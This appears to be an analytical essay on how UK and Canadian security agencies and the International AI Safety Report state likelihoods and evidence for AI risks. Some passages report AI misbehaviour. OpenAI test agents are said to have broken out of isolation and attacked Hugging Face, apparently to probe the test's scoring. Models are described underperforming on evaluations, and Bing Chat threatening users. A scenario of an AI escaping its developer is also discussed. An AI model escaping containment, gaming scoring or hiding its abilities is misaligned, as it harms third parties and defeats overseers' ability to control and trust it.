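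| AI disappoints | Somewhat better versions of the AI of 2023 | Large companies, with smaller ones catching up | Disappointed investors, unequal benefits, some misuse |

GO-Science writes that "scenarios are not predictions" and gives none of them a probability. This is reasonable, because a detailed scenario is almost always improbable. A scenario with five independent features, each with a 50% chance, would occur only about 3% of the time, so its probability would mostly reflect how much detail the writer had included. GO-Science could still have estimated the chance of broader events, such as the most capable systems in 2030 being open-source.

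A reader also cannot divide 100% probability among the five scenarios, because they do not cover every possible future. GO-Science left out new government interventions because it wanted officials to use the scenarios to test possible policies. It also excluded futures that are "largely benign or favourable", since most of the experts thought that policy intervention would be needed. The scenarios therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a good outcome is, and someone who treats them as a sample of possible futures will be too pessimistic.

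Scenarios help planners by showing how a policy would work under particular conditions. GO-Science gives the example of rules on transparency and oversight, which would have much less effect in a world with little international cooperation because they would apply in only a few jurisdictions. An official told only that AGI had, say, a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 would not know this. Scenarios also make it easier to find policies that help in several futures. Better defences against fraud, for example, would be useful in the "Wild West" scenario and still have some value if AI disappoints.

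Scenarios are much less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only if highly capable open-source agents appear. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that is above 5%. "Plausible" could mean 2% or 40%, so the official still needs a probability. If nobody provides one, the official will probably make a private guess that others can't check.

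Officials seem to want the scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the 2023 set as widely used across government and "in regular demand". This is the office's own account, and it doesn't show whether the scenarios changed any decision. The same report introduces an updated set of five. Its PDF edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, names them Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to progress that takes off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

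### How the National Risk Register scores risks

The government does put probabilities on scenarios elsewhere, in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The register covers acute risks, which are events severe enough to require an emergency response, such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks.

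For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a page for an earlier edition, defines likelihood as the percentage chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. Officials also assess the impact in seven broad categories. The likelihood and impact scores, each from 1 to 5, determine the risk's position on a grid.

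Local emergency planners use similar grids. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) has the five likelihood bands below. They probably match the national ones, since the fourth band is the same as the "five to 25" per cent likelihood that the 2023 register gave a serious cyber attack, according to Professional Security.

| Score | Likelihood | Yardstick terms for this range |
|---|---|---|
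| 1 (very low) | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 (low) | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 (medium) | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 (high) | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 (very high) | Above 25% | Everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Emergency planners thus use "high" for roughly the same likelihood that intelligence analysts call "highly unlikely". The planners' bands suit their purpose, because they need to distinguish a disaster with a 3% chance from one with a 0.1% chance, and the analysts' yardstick has one term for both. But the UK government's guide for new readers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), adds to the confusion by calling all the listed risks "realistic possible manifestations". An official who knows the yardstick could easily mistake this for "realistic possibility", which means a 40–50% chance.

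The assessment period also affects the score. An event with a 4% chance each year scores 3 over one year. Over five years, if the years are independent, the chance is $1 - 0.96^5 \approx 18\%$, which scores 4. A score or a word such as "unlikely" is therefore hard to interpret without the period it covers.

### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government's National Risk Register first included AI in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, but not as an event with a score. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a longer-term challenge that erodes the economy, community, way of life or national security. The *National Risk Register 2025* has a section on chronic risks separate from its grid, and in July 2025 the government published a companion volume on 26 of them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

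That volume lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among its technology risks, alongside cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies. The government says it does not score chronic risks because their "systemic and enduring nature" makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Instead, officials reviewed the evidence on each risk's current status, used scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which risks were likely to interact, steps that do not produce a likelihood band.

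Organisations can use the results to write their own scenarios. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, firms try to hire more cyber security staff, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms exposed. The government then asks participants to trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead and advises them, "Do not limit yourself to what seems likely or acceptable". This is good advice for a workshop meant to find problems nobody has thought of. It is harder to choose among those problems afterwards, and the government suggests only that participants keep the most challenging scenario and prioritise their top three interventions.

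The reason for leaving out probabilities is convincing for gradual changes. AI is already affecting society to some degree, so it makes little sense to ask for the chance that its effects occur "at least once". The reason is much less convincing for a sudden loss of control. The discussion paper describes two ways of losing control. The gradual transfer of decisions to AI fits the definition of a chronic risk, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks infrastructure would be an emergency. The government could describe such an event as a reasonable worst-case scenario and give it a likelihood band. Experts would disagree, perhaps by several bands, and there are no past national emergencies of this kind from which to calculate a frequency, but those are reasons to publish a wide range with low confidence rather than to treat the event as chronic.

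On 20 February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government keeps all risks under review, that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next register would include them, and he gave no likelihoods from the department's register. In March, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister at that department, answered a related question, also under the title *Artificial Intelligence*, by saying that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". The yardstick includes the term "realistic possibility", but not "possibility" alone.

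The 2026 register added seven risks, including interference in the UK's democratic process and several cyber threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among the new scenarios. Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. These accounts suggest that the register still treats AI mainly as something that worsens other risks, although they don't rule out a separate AI score elsewhere in it. If officials do treat AI this way, better AI could move a cyber attack into a higher band, but the band alone would not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

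## Cyber security agencies' assessments of AI

Three months after the UK government published Annex B, the NCSC issued its own forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), which covers the following two years. In its May 2025 assessment, which covers the period to 2027, the agency judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely". The analysts used classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources for both. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden described the 2025 edition as a declassified intelligence assessment when he presented it. Neither edition includes references or confidence ratings.

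In both assessments, the NCSC states that it uses the probability yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". This is a much stronger commitment than the government made in its discussion paper or Annex A, and readers can check whether each sentence meets it.

### How the judgements changed between editions

Each edition opens with a list of key judgements. The table shows all of them and marks the subjects that the NCSC covered in a key judgement in one edition but only in the main text of the other.

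| Judgement | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes attacks more frequent and more damaging | Almost certain (95–100%) | Almost certain (95–100%) |
| AI tools spread to more attackers | Almost certain (95–100%) | Highly likely (80–90%) |
| AI improves reconnaissance and the deception of victims | Almost certain (95–100%) | Main text: attackers almost certainly use AI for both already |
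| Faster analysis of stolen data makes attacks on the UK more damaging | Almost certain (95–100%) | Main text: highly likely (80–90%), as one of several uses of AI that together increase the impact of attacks |
| Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely (80–90%) | Main text: no term |
| More advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | None |
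| Easier access for novices adds to the ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | None |
| The threat comes from improved versions of existing techniques | No term | Main text: highly likely (80–90%) |
| All types of attacker already use AI | No term | Main text: almost certain (95–100%) |
| A gap opens between systems that keep pace with AI threats and systems that do not | None | Almost certain (95–100%) |
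| Keeping pace with frontier AI is critical to cyber resilience | None | Almost certain (95–100%) |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag or stay the same | None | Realistic possibility (40–50%) |
| AI in the UK's own technology gives attackers more to attack | Outside the scope | Almost certain (95–100%) |
| Poor security gives attackers more opportunity to misuse AI | None | Almost certain (95–100%) |

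Few judgements in the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments can be compared directly. For example, the NCSC rated the spread of AI tools "almost certain" in 2024 and "highly likely" in 2025, but the claim also changed. In 2024, it expected better tools to become available to criminals and states. In 2025, it expected them to reach "an expanded range" of attackers, which is a harder condition to meet, so the lower probability doesn't mean that the analysts had become less worried.

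The main text shows a clearer change. Attackers often exploit a newly disclosed flaw before organisations have installed the fix. In 2024, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI would make this problem worse. By 2025, the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and the agency was "almost certain" that AI would reduce it further.

The 2025 edition added a likelihood term to the two judgements that had none in 2024. The NCSC replaced its flat statement that attackers were using AI with "almost certainly", more likely because its analysts were following their own rule more closely than because they had become less sure.

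The 2025 edition also sometimes uses different likelihood terms for similar claims in the key judgements and the main text. In the key judgements, the NCSC writes that there will "almost certainly" be a gap between well-defended and vulnerable systems, "making cyber security at scale increasingly important". A heading in the main text uses "likely" (55–75%) for the same point about cyber security at scale. The NCSC also judges that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more efficient, "leading to" more frequent and intense threats, but the main text uses "highly likely" for the increase in volume and impact. The lower term might be right because the sentence in the main text also predicts that the increase will come from existing techniques, and two claims together are less probable than one. But it is unclear whether "almost certainly" in the key judgement was meant to cover what comes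 after "leading to".

Including headings and repeats, the NCSC used yardstick terms 23 times in 2024 and 36 times in 2025. "Almost certain" accounts for 9 of the 23 and 19 of the 36. Only four uses in each edition express a chance of 50% or less. The 2025 edition uses "remote chance", the term that nobody used in Annex B, for the possibility that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

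All the 2024 judgements also assume "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period. The NCSC defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, so readers have no way to tell when the assumption has failed. It also gives no probability for such a breakthrough. In 2025, the agency dropped the assumption and wrote instead, "Technical surprise is likely." This is more candid, but the agency does not explain how a surprise would affect the other judgements. Faster progress than expected would make most of the "almost certain" judgements even more likely to be correct, but would weaken the judgement that full automation was unlikely.

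### How the NCSC stated the size of AI's effect

"Almost certain" describes how probable an effect is, and the effect could still be tiny. In 2024, the NCSC addressed this by adding a table of how much AI would improve the capability of three groups of attackers over two years. From smallest to largest, the NCSC's ratings are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" on its own means a larger improvement than "moderate uplift".

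| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
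| Moving between computers in a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's ratings of uplift are useful because they show where the gains fall. Novices gain most in deceiving people, for example, but "from a low base", so they can still be far behind a state's hackers after a large improvement. However, the NCSC doesn't say whether "significant" means twice as many successful attacks or ten times as many, so nobody could check afterwards whether the uplift was significant or only moderate.

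In one cell of its table, the NCSC gives a likelihood instead of the size of the gain. Highly capable states have a "realistic possibility of uplift" in malware and exploits, so the chance of some gain is 40–50%, but the gain could be anything from minimal to significant. The main text explains why the analysts were unsure. AI could generate malware that evades current security filters "only if it is trained on quality exploit data", and there was a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough malware to train it. If that much data is necessary, the chance of a state producing such malware with AI can't be above 50%, and it is lower if training might fail even with good data. This is one of the few places where a reader can work out an upper limit on the probability of something that "could" happen.

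The other 14 cells give sizes but no likelihoods, and the main text does not support reading them all as near certain. The NCSC writes that significant uplift for novices in simple operations such as spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at particular people) is "almost certain", but that established criminal groups are "likely" to have the data and resources to gain "some uplift". The table lists both gains without qualification, although the first has a chance of at least 95% and the second may have a chance of only 55%.

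The main text and the table also sometimes differ on the size of the uplift. According to the main text, other states and most companies that sell to states will gain "moderate" uplift in deceiving people and copying data, but the table lists the larger "uplift" for both. The analysts also thought it "highly likely" that gains in areas such as malware development would be limited to attackers who were already capable, yet the table gives novices moderate uplift in malware and exploits. Perhaps they meant novices who buy tools from more skilled criminals, which the table mentions elsewhere.

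### Predictions without a yardstick term

The NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every prediction, but both editions contain predictions that don't use it. In 2024, it wrote that any AI breakthrough "could have significant implications" for malware, and that AI "will make it difficult for everyone" to tell whether an email is genuine. It also wrote of "a realistic possibility that these factors may become less important". On the yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is a 40–50% chance, but "may" makes the estimate less precise. Read literally, it is the chance that the factors could become less important, not that they will.

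The NCSC's 2025 assessment no longer uses "could" or "may" outside the glossary, which is an improvement, but it still uses "will" without qualification. For example, it states that "only highly capable state actors" with the necessary money, data and expertise "will be able to harness the full potential of AI" in advanced operations, and that AI-enabled criminal services "will uplift" novices. It also warns of "a risk that developers will prioritise an accelerated release schedule over security considerations". The word "risk" has no probability range attached, and many people would say developers were already doing this.

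Readers can treat some of these sentences as consequences of a calibrated judgement nearby. The sentence about novices follows a prediction that skilled criminals will "highly likely" concentrate on getting around safeguards and selling AI tools as a service. Novices can't benefit from these services unless somebody offers them, so their benefiting should be no more likely than the services appearing. A flat "will" is therefore sometimes less certain than "almost certainly", even though it sounds more certain. Without such context, readers can infer only that the analysts expected the event.

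The opposite problem also occurs, because the yardstick's terms are ordinary English words. The 2025 edition describes zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix, as "likely unknown". Applying the yardstick here would wrongly imply that somebody already knows about 25–45% of them. NCSC's press release for the 2024 assessment, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, attributes to the National Crime Agency the view that another type of cyber crime was "unlikely" to replace ransomware in 2024. On the yardstick, that would mean at least a one-in-four chance of replacement within the year, which is surely more than the agency meant.

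### Fully automated attacks by 2027

The most important judgement to check is in the main text of the NCSC's 2025 assessment, not among its key judgements. The NCSC wrote that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and added, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." It was "almost certain" that these actors would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and changing malware quickly to avoid detection.

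The two sentences are inconsistent about how likely full automation is. The NCSC's "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance that somebody develops such attacks, but "will need to remain in the loop" rules them out. A company that planned its defences around the second sentence would be ignoring that chance.

An attack in July 2026 may have been the kind the NCSC had in mind. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible.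 Given that delay, it seems unlikely that a skilled person was "in the loop".

On the most natural reading, the attack probably counts, because the NCSC's concern was whether AI could carry out a serious intrusion without expert help, and the victim was a real company. It is a stronger case than JADEPUFFER or Google's exploit_agent, since people chose to deploy those tools against others. The NCSC's wording leaves some doubt, though. It didn't define "advanced", and a reader could reserve the word for operations that only well-resourced states carry out. "Development" usually suggests that an attacker set out to build an automated capability, whereas here a developer was running a test and the agents went beyond it. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test's scoring worked.

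The exact deadline does not affect this case, because July 2026 is before all three possible end dates. "To 2027" could end on 1 January or 31 December 2027, and "the next two years", the phrase used in the NCSC press release, would end in May 2027.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a different kind of evidence with its simulated 32-step network attack. A model that completes every step without help has shown that it can sustain a long attack, which the international group of scientists said models could not do in early 2026. That would weaken the NCSC's reason for thinking that skilled people had to stay involved. It would not settle the judgement by itself, because a simulated network may lack the defenders and monitoring that a real attacker would face, and because no real target has been attacked. But it would count for much more if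 "development" means only that the capability exists.

Even if everyone agreed that a fully automated advanced attack had taken place, the word "unlikely" would not be wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. If a rival forecaster had put the chance at 80%, the rival would have given the event $0.80/0.30 \approx 2.7$ times the probability that the NCSC did, which is a modest reason to trust the rival more next time. By contrast, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the unqualified statement about skilled people.

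### The NCSC's later judgements

The NCSC returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which accompanied its annual review and covers current trends and projections to 2028. The review's most widely reported judgement is that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on the UK's critical national infrastructure is "highly likely" by 2028. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that the review also judges it "highly likely" that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations over that period.

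Neither judgement revises the one on full automation, because criminals can direct every stage of a ransomware attack themselves and still use malware that contains AI. A revision would apply a new likelihood term to the same event, for example "fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are likely to 2028". The summary of the review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), suggests considerable continuity. AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

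The attacks that the NCSC has observed since September 2026 also fit much of what it expected in 2025. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* describes a significant rise in incidents in which attackers combine AI agents with software meant for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), often using cheap open models. The attacks took down some services and breached some systems, but none of the vulnerabilities was new. The agency had thought it "highly likely" that AI would increase attacks by improving existing techniques, and "almost certain" that most groups would use commercial and open-source models. If anything surprised the agency, it was probably the speed. In December, Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the agency's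 site.

The NCSC's leaders do not always use the yardstick when they speak in public. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes a November warning by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. "Real prospect" is not a yardstick term and could mean 20% or 80%. Horne had been more careful in a June lecture, where he gave the agency's view that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

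Calibrated terms also tend to change when other people repeat them. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the trade association's summary of the review, says that AI-powered malware will "likely" feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. Tech Monitor similarly reported in 2025 that AI tools would "likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, which the NCSC had called almost certain. The agency's own headline in November strengthened the claim by omitting any likelihood term. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) announces that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". Most people will see only the headline or a summary, so they can easily miss the likelihood that analysts chose.

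### The Canadian assessment of the 2025 election

Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), uses a different scale. Its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tracks threats to elections. CSE's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, published in March 2025 before that year's general election, covers only threats that involve AI.

| CSE term | CSE range | Nearest British term | British range |
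|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–9% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 10–24% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–39% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–59% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 60–74% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 75–89% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certainly | 90–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The Canadian ranges are nearly symmetrical and have no gaps between whole percentages, so an analyst can express an estimate of 22% or 52% without changing it to fit a range. CSE says the percentages come from logic, available information and earlier judgements rather than statistical analysis. It also lists "possibly" among the terms that convey probability "according to the chart", but the chart has no range for that term.

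CSE's main conclusion is that AI-enabled cyber activity, or disinformation of any kind, is "very unlikely (i.e. roughly 10-30% chance)" to do fundamental damage to the integrity of the election. Wintle and colleagues found this format, with the range in the sentence, the most helpful to readers. But the range conflicts with CSE's own chart, where "very unlikely" stops at 24%, so an estimate of 28% would be "very unlikely" in the summary and "unlikely" in the chart.

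The number also makes the sentence much less reassuring. A 10–30% chance that somebody fundamentally undermines a national election would justify drastic precautions, but nothing else in the assessment is that alarming. CSE had found 102 reported cases of generative AI being used against 41 elections in 2023 and 2024, but it thought that most foreign AI-generated content gained little visibility. The analysts may well have believed the chance was below 10%. The term for that was "almost no chance", which CSE did not use for any of its judgements. The term sounds dismissive, and an agency that used it before a compromised election would look foolish, so analysts have a reason to choose the next term up.

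The other "very unlikely" judgement is about a destructive cyber attack on election infrastructure, such as one that paralyses telecommunications on election day. CSE's 10–24% estimate applies only if there is no imminent or direct armed conflict.

CSE had not observed anyone using generative AI to deceive political figures or election bodies into giving up access, but could not "rule out the possibility it has already happened". This wording is reasonable because AI-written messages are hard to identify, but it gives no probability. CSE did judge it "likely" (60–74%) that attackers would do this within two years. It also judged that AI-enabled phishing against democratic targets would "almost certainly" (90–99%) increase over the same period. Phishing is a way of deceiving people into giving up access, and it can't increase without happening, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless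 "democratic targets" covers many more people than political figures and election bodies.

CSE declined to forecast how far any particular piece of disinformation would catch on among Canadians, calling it "unpredictable". That word is more informative than "could", because readers learn that the analysts considered the question and had no useful estimate.

CSE's judgements about Canada's election of 28 April 2025 can now be checked, but some are much easier to check than others. A nationwide telecommunications failure on election day would have been obvious. It is harder to establish whether AI "fundamentally" undermined the election's integrity, because CSE did not set a threshold for this. CSE also judged it "very likely" (75–89%) that China, Russia and Iran would use AI tools to try to interfere. Checking that requires evidence against each country, and CSE could not credibly attribute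 about 49% of the AI-enabled activity it had observed in earlier elections.

If neither of the two events that CSE called "very unlikely" happened during the election, that would be little evidence about whether the term was right. If the events were independent and each had a 17% chance, the middle of the term's range in CSE's chart, neither would happen about 69% of the time. If each had a 2% chance, neither would happen about 96% of the time. The absence of both events would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4, which is far too little to show that CSE should have written "almost no chance".

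## How the International AI Safety Report describes its evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence for each risk at length and relies much less on likelihood terms than the British and Canadian agencies do. Those agencies define their likelihood terms but seldom describe the evidence behind a judgement.

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96. Two shorter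 updates appeared in October and November 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts.

Unlike the 2025 edition, the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report focuses on emerging risks because policymakers find it hardest to decide what to do where scientific understanding is most limited. Its evidence is therefore likely to be weaker than that in a survey of everything AI does.

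More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The companies that reviewed the 2026 draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept, so in principle no government or company can veto a sentence.

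According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, so it is hard to tell how many of them would agree with a particular statement about the evidence. IPCC authors rate agreement on individual findings, but Bengio and colleagues claim only "a high degree of convergence" on their core findings. One of these is that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. The interim edition had a section headed "Differing views", but neither full report lists such a section in its contents.

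### The evidence dilemma

The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since the writers finished, and that there was no information yet to confirm or rule out major new risks. He also described the project's central problem, which is that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks "without having a large body of scientific evidence available".

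The International AI Safety Report 2026 aims to help policymakers deal with the "evidence dilemma", a term the January 2025 report also used. The 2026 glossary defines it as the challenge of having to decide what to do about a new technology while "strong scientific evidence" on its benefits and dangers is still missing. Policymakers who act early may create ineffective or unnecessary regulations, and those who wait may allow serious harm. The introduction adds that early interventions can themselves be harmful. The report doesn't define "strong" evidence, so nobody can tell when there is enough to end the dilemma.

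The problem is partly scientific. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, which only partly matches their aim of a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. The finished model has billions or trillions of parameters (adjustable numbers), and researchers often can't trace how an input led to an output. They therefore can't give the numerical assurances that older safety-critical industries often require, such as a maximum failure rate.

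Testing a model before release does not make up for this, because the results do not reliably predict how the model will behave in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks (standardised tests). In other experiments, models performed below their true ability during a test, so a reassuring result may mean only that the test failed to reveal what the model can do.

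Developers hold much of the remaining evidence. They know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how a model performed in internal tests, but they keep a lot of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than the ones the public can use.

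The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Even a sound study can describe a model that hardly anyone still uses by the time officials read about it.

Better science takes time, but a government could require developers to hand over much of their private information. The strongest criticism of waiting for evidence is based on this difference.

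### Whether to wait for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. They first argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Stopping a model from making openly harmful statements about a group of people is fairly easy, but the same model may still show subtler biases that are harder to detect. And a disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because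 of that record.

Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Process rules might make developers register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a good reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the UK had only one, a government institute for AI.

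Others worry more about acting too early. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for keeping existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper and Bommasani are both in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which presents the dilemma without recommending either course.

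Bengio and colleagues give an example of how early rules can go wrong. Some governments apply extra requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power while answering, which does not count towards the threshold, so the rules may miss some very capable models. Bengio and colleagues also warn that broad restrictions on AI for hacking could hold back defenders, who need many of the same tools to find and fix vulnerabilities.

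Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules on the grounds that a badly placed one mainly makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, but it does not cover dangerous models below it. Officials with an outdated register might believe they know about every important model. An incomplete register is still more useful than none, provided somebody keeps the threshold up to date.

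One objection to process rules is that they could lead to stricter ones, since the information they produce could prompt bans or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply convincingly that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They are less convincing about the burden on developers. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to the most demanding measures, but this is little evidence of what the measures would cost a company with 20 employees.

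Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker still. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this to a similar statement about AI. But by 1965 there was already a great deal of evidence that smoking causes cancer, while there is still very little for some AI risks, so asking for more evidence can be reasonable for AI even though it was an excuse for tobacco. Casper and colleagues also note that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

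The two sides' rhetoric overstates their disagreement. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and they reserve their high standard for policies that are hard to reverse or otherwise "highly committal". The sides differ mainly in that Casper and colleagues want governments to compel developers to provide information, while the 2024 article leaves this open. Since January 2025, several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how useful these measures are.

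### Phrases without a scale

The descriptions of method at the front of the two full reports do not include a scale for the strength of evidence, and neither does the 2026 glossary. The glossary defines "risk", "evidence dilemma" and "robustness", the last only as a property of AI systems. It has no entries for "robust", "early", "mixed" or "limited" evidence, although all four descriptions appear in the reports.

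The introduction to the 2026 edition roughly divides risks by the type of evidence for them. Some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have "robust empirical evidence". For others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, the report relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This division is helpful, but the type of evidence does not determine its strength. For example, a careful laboratory experiment may be much better evidence than a large collection of newspaper stories.

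"Robust" and "limited" are also the top and bottom grades on the IPCC's scale for evidence. Readers used to IPCC reports could easily assume that Bengio and colleagues use the words as grades too.

"Early evidence" describes how recent the research is, which may have little to do with how good it is. The early evidence on employment includes national-level studies from Denmark and the United States, while the early evidence on critical thinking includes a study of 666 people who rated their own thinking habits. The verbs are slightly more informative, since the International AI Safety Report says early evidence "shows" no effect on overall employment but "suggests" that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. The weaker verb is presumably deliberate, but the report states no rule for distinguishing the two.

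### The "Evidence gaps" parts

Each section on a risk has a part headed "Evidence gaps" that explains what researchers don't know and often why. These explanations are in some ways more useful than a grade, because they can show whether the evidence may overstate or understate a risk. For example, victims of AI-enabled fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment, so the number of known cases is almost certainly too low, which an official can take into account.

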